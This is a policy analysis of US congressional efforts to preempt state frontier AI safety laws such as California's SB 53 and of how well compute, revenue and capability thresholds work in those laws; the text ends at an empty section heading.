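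### The 2025 attempts

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill 215–214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models." It also covered automated decision systems, so it would have blocked Colorado's 2024 act as well as any AI safety law a state passed during the decade. The clause imposed no duties on developers.

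Some Senate Republicans objected to giving up state protections without a federal law to replace them. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects artists from AI imitations of their voices and images, told a hearing that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive federal law, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on $500 million of new broadband funding. Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' likenesses, but abandoned it a day later.

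On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause. The margin understates support for the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it because, without Blackburn, he no longer had the votes to keep it.

Republican leaders tried again that November, when they considered adding preemption to the defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were seeking support for language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so leaders often attach measures that could not pass alone. But the bill usually needs votes from both parties, and Democrats and some Republicans still opposed preemption while no federal standard was ready. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded in early December that the defense bill was the wrong place for preemption,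 and the final text left it out. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws days later.

### From a moratorium to a replacement

In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt some state AI laws but provided no bill text. The framework also did not resolve the two parties' disagreement over what to require of companies in exchange for preemption. The White House was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Democrats had little reason to support preemption without them.

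On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members of each party joined them. The sponsors argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Research on repeals in Congress gives their argument some support, since laws that one party passes alone are more likely to be repealed.

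Section 121 of the draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have regulated how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish a safety framework much like the one SB 53 requires, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

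Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's training-data law and part of its law on labeling AI-generated content. It said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. But the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In either case, companies would no longer have had to meet the state requirements.

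The draft met opposition from several directions:

- Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor on AI regulation into a ceiling.
- A House Democratic commission on AI also rejected the draft, as McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes.
- Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.
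- LawAI called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part of the draft that deals with frontier models, then introduced it in July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause would have blocked even light state rules on transparency and evaluation. The group backed the July bill after the sponsors limited preemption to catastrophic risk, according to Trahan's office in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

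That revision did not spare SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because they address catastrophic risk. It mainly protected other state laws, such as California's training-data law. The July bill also has no end date for preemption, so the three frontier laws would be preempted permanently rather than suspended for three years.

The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which listed no further action as of September.

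### What the FRONTIER Act would do to the three state laws

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) says that no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and verification, or safety incident reports. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

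The word "new" could frustrate that aim. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they predate the federal act, and that the clause blocks only later additions. The sponsors could answer that a state can hardly "enforce" a law it has not yet passed, so the clause must reach existing laws. "New" could also mean anything beyond the federal requirements, which would let states keep identical duties. The sponsors' summary supports the broadest reading, but it is not part of the bill. If Congress wants to displace SB 53, deleting the word would be safer.

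The next table assumes the sponsors' reading.

| State duty or proposal | Would the July bill displace it? | Federal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Published framework, with minimum contents that a federal official sets |
| Following the framework | Unclear, because the clause covers disclosure | Duty to comply with the federal framework |
| Reporting incidents to the state | Yes | Reports to the Commerce Department |
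| Confidential risk summaries | Yes | Reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Yearly audits in Illinois | Yes | Yearly audits of large developers |
| Registration in New York and Illinois | Probably | Federal registration |
| Whistleblower protection in California and Illinois | Probably not | None |
| A kill switch, as Governor Newsom has suggested | Probably not | Emergency orders to restrict a model |

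The last row is surprising because the July bill, on its wording, would end California's mildest duties while leaving the state free to try much stricter ones. The bill's three areas all concern information and outside checks, so they don't cover a state law that requires developers to be able to shut a model down or forbids them to release a dangerous one. A developer could still argue that such a law obstructs the federal scheme.

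Some of the federal duties would be stronger than the state duties they would replace. SB 53 usually requires a developer to report an incident only if someone has been hurt or property damaged. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model and any unauthorized access to its weights. The act would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack. Each day of a continuing violation could bring a separate $1 million penalty, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

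The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No state has an equivalent power. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on such grounds, so it would limit improvised measures like the export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

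Developers that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, checks mainly whether a developer has followed its own plan and the transparency rules.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and could sue developers under the federal act. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause. California could therefore still penalize a company that broke its own framework, but the federal government would set the framework's minimum contents.

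The bill's weakest part is its timetable. It would require a federal official to write minimum standards for frameworks within 180 days, and large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. But the clause displacing state law has no delayed start. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California's framework duty could end that day, and the federal duty might not begin until March 1, 2028. Illinois's framework and audit duties, due to start in January 2028, would never take effect.

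The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned of this kind of gap in a June critique of a federal blueprint from OpenAI, noting that preemption can take effect quickly, while evaluation methods and a pool of certified assessors may take years to build. Congress could avoid the problem in the FRONTIER Act by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

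### After the midterms

By September 2026 the Senate was working on its own framework. On September 16 a coalition led by safety and consumer groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and "a strong floor" that would let states go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Public Knowledge signed the letter, so its support for the FRONTIER Act does not mean it prefers a federal ceiling. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, also had a frontier AI framework under discussion.

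Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January after the November elections, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, a Lawfare article. Smith expects state laws to continue to vary but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Also in November, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep standards stronger than the federal ones. This is the most important change for state laws in any of the proposals, because it would make the federal standards a minimum instead of a maximum. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer, and California could add a kill switch requirement without first defending it against a federal preemption clause.

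On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline for another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Preemption disputes depend on a bill's exact wording, which an outline leaves open.

The table compares the main proposals that would affect state law.

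| Proposal | Effect on state law | Duration | State laws displaced | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Bars enforcement of laws "regulating artificial intelligence models" | 10 years | Most AI laws | None |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Makes a pause in enforcement a condition of new broadband money | 10 years, cut to 5 in a deal that collapsed | Most AI laws in states that take the money | None |
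| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress to preempt some laws | No bill text | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Bars laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | 3 years | Frontier safety laws, California's training-data law and part of SB 942 | Safety frameworks, audits and whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bars "new substantive obligations" in three areas | Permanent | Main duties of the frontier safety laws | Frameworks, audits, incident reports and outside verification |
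| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Keeps stronger state standards | No expiring ban | Few, if any, of the stronger duties | A revised version of the July bill's duties |

Over 18 months, the proposals came to displace fewer state laws and require more of developers. This fits the earlier cases of spam, food labels and chemicals, in which Congress replaced state rules with federal ones. But the July bill was the most dangerous proposal of 2026 for the frontier laws, because it was permanent, targeted them specifically and won support from groups that had opposed the broader draft.

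### The argument over one national rule

Supporters of preemption say that a company should not have to follow a different AI law in every state. Obernolte and Trahan presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the libertarian Cato Institute's analysis of Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) argues that such patchworks have proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies, and that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it unified the rules.

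State laws on frontier safety barely form a patchwork yet. California, New York and Illinois all built theirs around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). One framework can satisfy all three laws, and a company that meets the 72-hour deadline for incident reports will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Separate registrations, fees and forms add some costs, and Illinois's audits will cost more, but only companies with revenue above $500 million have to pay for them.

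The experience Londono cites is also mixed. State spam rules caused marketers real trouble, but businesses have lived with fifty different data breach laws for years. The patchwork argument will strengthen if states start to impose incompatible requirements, such as different tests before release.

Ordinary businesses would gain little from the FRONTIER Act. McGuireWoods observed that the June draft's frontier requirements would not apply to most companies that use AI in their daily work. The July bill expressly lets states regulate the use of AI through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws, so an employer that uses hiring software in ten states would still have to check the rules in each one.

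Another argument is that AI models are sold nationwide, so one large state can end up setting policy for everyone. A developer that changes its safety practices to comply with California law will normally change them for customers in Texas too, although Texans did not elect California's legislature. This objection is fair in principle, and Congress has the power to act on it. But the frontier laws mostly require companies to publish information, which Texans can also read, and do not restrict what companies may sell in Texas. The objection would be stronger against a state ban on releasing a model.

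National security is the best argument for federal action. States can't control exports or see classified intelligence about foreign weapons programs, and they are less able than the federal government to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon. LawAI praised the June draft for trying to address the national security risks of the most advanced systems in an open and lawful way. A company might also be in danger if it had to send details of an unpatched security hole to several state offices, because a foreign government could hack any of them.

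But that argument supports adding federal powers, and it supports removing state duties only where the two interfere with each other. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a dangerous model while California still required its developer to publish a framework. Congress could protect sensitive incident reports by requiring states to accept a secure federal filing. SB 53 already allows California to accept federal filings made under a qualifying federal standard.

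Defenders of state authority point out that no federal substitute exists. If Congress had passed the 2025 moratorium, no state could have enforced a frontier safety law, and developers would have had only voluntary commitments to follow. The FRONTIER Act would provide a substitute, in some ways a tougher one. That is a good argument for preemption once the federal duties are in force and the Commerce Department has the staff to enforce them, but not for displacing state law a year earlier. Federal enforcement could also weaken over time. The July bill reduces this risk by letting opted-in state attorneys general sue, though they could enforce only what federal law required.

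States also let the country test different approaches. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law and could serve as a blueprint for Congress. The FRONTIER Act is consistent with this finding, since it uses the same compute threshold as the three state laws, defines catastrophic risk in much the same way, and requires yearly audits, as Illinois does. The three state laws are nearly identical, so they arguably test few different approaches. The main exception is the Illinois audits. Nobody will know how well they work before 2028, so preempting them in 2027 would end the test before it produced a result.

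States can act faster than Congress, but they do not always do so, which weakens the argument for state authority based on speed. Carson says that state lawmakers have served as a backstop on technology while Congress stalled, and the record on frontier safety supports him. But California has not amended SB 53 since the Hugging Face hack. A federal floor would let states respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress, and it would burden companies little unless a state used that freedom.

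A federal law need not match the state laws exactly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft changed the definition of a critical safety incident and the penalty structure. Such changes can fix mistakes in the state laws, but they can also remove protections that seemed minor during negotiations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Since California's protection for employees probably falls outside the preempted areas, this omission is a reason both to amend the federal bill and to keep the state law.

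### Why any bill is hard to pass

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because senators can filibuster, or prolong debate to prevent a vote, unless 60 of them agree to end it. No party has had 60 seats since early 2010. A preemption bill therefore needs support from both parties, and the groups that want strong federal duties tend to object most to losing state laws.

Budget reconciliation, the main way around a filibuster, lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Republicans used it for the 2025 bill that contained the moratorium. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim. The Senate then needs 60 votes to keep the provision.

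Cruz tied the ban on state AI laws to broadband money because senators could easily have challenged a plain ban under the rule against non-budget provisions in reconciliation bills. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on that rule, let a version of Cruz's text stay in the bill, but the ban failed because it lacked the votes. From January, Republicans will control neither chamber and cannot start a reconciliation bill of their own.

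Each party can block the other's preferred bill, so the state laws stay in force unless the two compromise. Senate Republicans could block a Democratic bill that put new duties on developers and let states add more. If it passed, Trump might well veto it, since he has demanded that Congress limit state AI laws, and an override needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Democrats can now keep a federal ceiling on state rules from coming to a vote.

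The most likely compromise would preempt some state laws in exchange for strict federal duties, much like the July bill. A serious AI incident could make both parties more willing to accept this, because voters would expect Congress to act and companies would want a single set of rules to meet the new demands. The midterms have therefore reduced the risk of a moratorium more than the risk of a negotiated federal ceiling on state rules. Such a ceiling would now probably contain more exceptions for the states, since Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor.

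The next defense bill is the last large bill that Republicans have to pass before they lose control in January. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which combines a version that the House passed in July with one from the Senate committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions on subjects that include intelligence, water projects and forests. None has a title about AI. A preemption clause could still fit in the division called "Other Matters," but it would again need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to supply them in December when they can refuse preemption in January.

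Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to introduce it again. By then New York's law and the first Illinois duties will have taken effect.

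## Do compute and revenue thresholds help a law last?

Thresholds probably help the frontier AI laws stay on the books, but the laws will miss a growing number of dangerous models. The $500 million revenue test exempts small companies from most of the duties, so few firms have a reason to seek repeal. The compute test of 10^26 operations gives developers a rule they can apply before they start training. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and the threshold stays the same until legislators change it.

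### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, and in practice they would need longer because chips rarely run at full speed.

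A developer can estimate the total before training begins. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

In 2024 there was no standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler thought the details of the method mattered little, because the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. The details do matter little for most models, but a developer whose estimate is 9.5 × 10^25 would want to know exactly which computation counts.

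The largest dispute is over whether to count the training that follows pretraining, the first big run. In this later stage, developers fine-tune the model on narrower data and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and measuring it again for every new version would be impractical. SB 53 counts both stages. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 20% for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.08 × 10^26. SB 53 would cover that model, but a law with the same threshold that counted only pretraining would not.

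California's broader count of training compute has held up better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on later training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

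SB 53 usually doesn't cover a company that modifies someone else's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^23 to fine-tune it. The result is arguably a frontier model, because the compute count includes the original training run. But the California Legislature defined a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so the start-up has no obligations under SB 53.

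Distillation is a larger gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher," and the student can become nearly as capable with far less training. SB 53 counts the compute used to change a "preceding foundation model," but a student is normally a new model, so the teacher's compute probably does not count. New York's June 2025 text covered some distilled models, but the final text dropped that rule. The European Union's AI Act is stricter because its explanatory notes count the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

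If a large developer distills a model that falls below the compute threshold, its published framework does not have to cover that model, and SB 53 only encourages the developer to report incidents involving it. California's whistleblower protections, however, cover certain employees of a frontier developer who report catastrophic risks from any of its general-purpose models, regardless of training compute.

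### How 10^26 got into state law

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Developers of models trained with more compute than that had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, used about 5 × 10^25 operations, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The threshold was about twice that amount, so it applied only to later models.

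Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a training run of that size would cost about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25 operations, assuming an optimistic price for renting chips. A high threshold therefore exempted universities and most start-ups without naming them.

California's SB 1047 used the same compute threshold in 2024, but covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Eight months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold he had criticized. New York and Illinois copied that threshold.

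| Law or order | Compute threshold | Other test | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | None | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26 | More than $100 million in training cost | A state body, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Regulators can also designate models on other evidence | European Commission |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue, for most duties | Legislature |
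| New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature |

The EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk," which triggers duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. According to Kumar and Manning, about 30 public models were above that line in April 2025, but only two were above 10^26. The EU can also use benchmarks and other indicators to cover a model below the line, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains. A developer therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the EU's rules by distilling a model. SB 53 provides no comparable power.

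### From training cost to revenue

SB 1047's cost test would have become easier to avoid every year. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At their 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. After 2.1 years it would buy 2.9 × 10^26, so a developer could have used about twice as many operations to train a model without meeting the cost test.

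A compute threshold without a cost test has the opposite problem. At the same rate of improvement, a $70 million training run would cost $35 million after about two years and $7 million after seven. More companies could then afford to exceed the threshold, including some that could not easily pay for lawyers and safety staff.

The $500 million revenue test in SB 53 deals with this by giving smaller firms only light duties. It also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large corporation cannot avoid the main duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. The test is simple to apply because companies already calculate their revenue for other purposes.

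But revenue measures a company's sales, which may have little to do with the danger of its models. Suppose investors give a new laboratory $5 billion, and it trains a model with 10^27 operations and lets only its own researchers use it. The laboratory has almost no revenue. Under SB 53 it would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework. It would not have to produce the short report required at release either, because it has released nothing. The attorney general could not seek the act's main penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers.

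The revenue test also lags behind a firm's growth. A firm with $50 million in annual revenue that triples every year reaches an annual rate of $500 million after about 2.1 years. But SB 53 uses total revenue in the previous calendar year. If the firm earned $50 million in 2026, it would earn $150 million in 2027, $450 million in 2028 and $1.35 billion in 2029. It would become a large frontier developer only in January 2030. If revenue only doubled every year, the date would be January 2031.

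Inflation has the opposite effect, because SB 53 doesn't adjust its $500 million revenue threshold for rising prices. With 3% annual inflation, the threshold would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years, a small change compared with the growth of AI companies.

### How fast the compute threshold ages

The compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. More developers cross 10^26 operations as training budgets grow, but more efficient training also means a developer can match today's frontier models while staying below the threshold.

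Growth in compute budgets is the easier part to estimate. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that compute for frontier training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and predicts slower growth of about 3.5-fold. A developer whose largest run used 5 × 10^25 operations would take about five and a half months to double that and reach the 10^26 threshold at the faster rate, and between six and seven months at the slower one. A developer at 10^25 would need a tenfold increase, which would take between one and a half and two years.

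Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary much more. A common estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, two years after a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, a rival could match it with about 1.1 × 10^25 (10^26 ÷ 9). A forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argues for a far higher rate. In the discussion, participants mentioned declines of 16-fold to 26-fold at some capability levels, and one called the post's estimate too high.

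The last column of this table shows how soon a developer could stay below the 10^26-operation threshold and still match a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute to match a 10^26 model after one year | After two years | Time until a 10^27 model has a match below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
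| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The smallest figures in the table are the least reliable, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, a new model design saves almost no compute in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A developer with a small budget might therefore gain much less than the 60-fold rate suggests. This matters less for the legal threshold, because a developer just above 10^26 operations needs to save only a little compute to fall below it.

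The newest evidence suggests training progress sped up in 2026 but does not give a new efficiency rate. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

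Multiplying the threefold efficiency rate by seven would be a mistake, because loss can fall when a developer uses compute more efficiently or when it uses more compute, and OpenAI may have done both. A forum user plausibly suggests in gw's Shortform (2026) that OpenAI struggled to expand pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. That would make the earlier decline unusually slow and the later one unusually fast.

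In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher who says that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If so, an estimate of threefold efficiency gains a year is now probably too low. Even at that rate, the compute needed for a capability that today requires ten times California's compute threshold would fall below the threshold in early 2029.

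Compute that a developer uses after training creates another gap, because SB 53 does not count it. A model can often solve harder problems with more computing time for each one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. The benefit is limited, because an older model may be unable to use the extra time well. A law that counted this compute would have to treat the same model differently depending on how someone used it.

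### How many models and companies are covered?

Kumar and Manning's count of two models above 10^26 is from April 2025, so it is badly out of date. They forecast that the number would reach 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. If it grew by a constant percentage each year between those dates, about ten models would be above the threshold in December 2026, though the true number could be considerably higher.

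To make the forecast, they assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, estimated how much of it would go to training models for release, and divided that amount among large and small models as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. The forecast covers models worldwide, including some that California's law would not reach. It may also omit models too obscure to appear in the database they used.

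There are far fewer large frontier developers than models, because one company can train several. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the most likely to qualify. California keeps no official list of these developers, but New York's registration should produce one.

The state laws also use a revenue test, so growth in the number of models above the compute threshold matters less than it would under a compute test alone. If 30 small companies crossed 10^26 operations in 2028, each would have to send California little more than a short report at release and reports of any critical safety incidents. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) correctly warns that the law could cover many more developers as computing technology advances, but most of the cost would still fall on a few high-revenue companies.

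### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available way to decide which models to scrutinize further. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm. None of these links is reliable, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But a developer can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can help check the figure without seeing the model's design.

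They want regulators to use the threshold only as a first filter. Other laws use thresholds this way too. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and makes a fuller risk assessment only if it does. European law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their wider risks.

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. She also thinks policymakers overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

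Much of this criticism has proved correct. GPT-5 showed that a company's newest model may not be the one with the most training compute, and reinforcement learning has weakened the link between pretraining and ability. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, which looks less certain after the events of 2026. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds partly with the argument, now weaker, that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

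But Hooker's objection is stronger against a law that bans or restricts models than against one that requires information. A badly chosen compute threshold could keep a harmless product off the market if it decided which models a company could sell, but under the frontier laws it means that a company writes an unnecessary report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this distinction and concludes that a compute or cost threshold often has little downside when it triggers a duty such as registration. This makes a lower threshold easier to justify, though it does not answer the complaint that a threshold misses dangerous models.

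Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers an incentive to use less compute, which they already want to do. The extra incentive is probably small under SB 53. A developer with $70 million to spend on training will not accept a worse model to avoid writing a framework, especially if it already publishes one. The incentive would be much larger if crossing the threshold required a license or a long delay before release.

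### Would another test last longer?

The most obvious alternative is a threshold based on what a model can do. For example, a law could cover any model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon, even if it cost little to train. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as a better proxy for risk than training compute and as easier to evaluate than risk itself. A capability threshold would also hold up better as training became more efficient, because it would apply regardless of how the developer had produced the ability.

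The main weakness of a legal test based on dangerous abilities is that a developer cannot know the result until it has trained the model, and by then thieves may already have had a chance to steal the weights. Someone must also decide who runs the test, how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, and what to do when the test goes out of date. Small companies might have to test every model to prove that the law did not apply to them.

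SB 53 already combines the two approaches. Compute and revenue determine which companies must have a framework, and the framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, except that each company sets its own capability thresholds. The combination still fails for a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations, because its developer doesn't have to write a framework.

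In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of pretraining loss until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss threshold would account for gains in efficiency.

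A limit on pre-training loss would also be hard to write into a statute. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and different companies' figures are not directly comparable. A company could also manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, so its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. They expect auditors to notice a trick that crude, but not necessarily a subtler one. They still support the proposal as part of a wider agreement to slow AI development.

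A threshold could instead rise as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and it would rise to 10^27 once a run reached 10^28. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would keep rising.

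A moving threshold would keep the number of reports manageable, but a model does not become safer because a rival trains a larger one. A developer would also need to know the size of its competitors' training runs, which companies often keep secret. A moving threshold suits a regulator that wants to watch the leading companies much better than it suits a law about catastrophic risk, because the abilities of older models remain dangerous and become cheaper to reproduce.

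Lawmakers could also decide coverage by company and apply the duties to all of a covered company's general-purpose models. This would cover the models that large developers distill from their own. The federal FRONTIER Act would similarly base its outside verification requirement on a company's revenue and AI spending. But a size test would still miss a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply, and it could impose paperwork on large firms for harmless models.

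| Test | Can a developer apply it before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main problem over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, by estimate | Partly, through cloud providers | Misses efficient models |
| Training cost | Yes, roughly | With access to accounts | Falling prices let larger models escape |
| Company revenue | Yes | Usually | Misses laboratories that live on investment |
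| Capability tests | No | With access to the model | Tests go out of date |
| Pretraining loss | Only by forecast | With access to the model and shared test data | Misses gains from later training |
| Distance from the largest run | Only if rivals disclose theirs | With difficulty | Drops models that are still dangerous |

None of these tests, used alone, is clearly better for a state law. Compute is still the most practical first filter, but it would work better if the law had a second way to cover a model, as in Europe.

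### Who can change the number?

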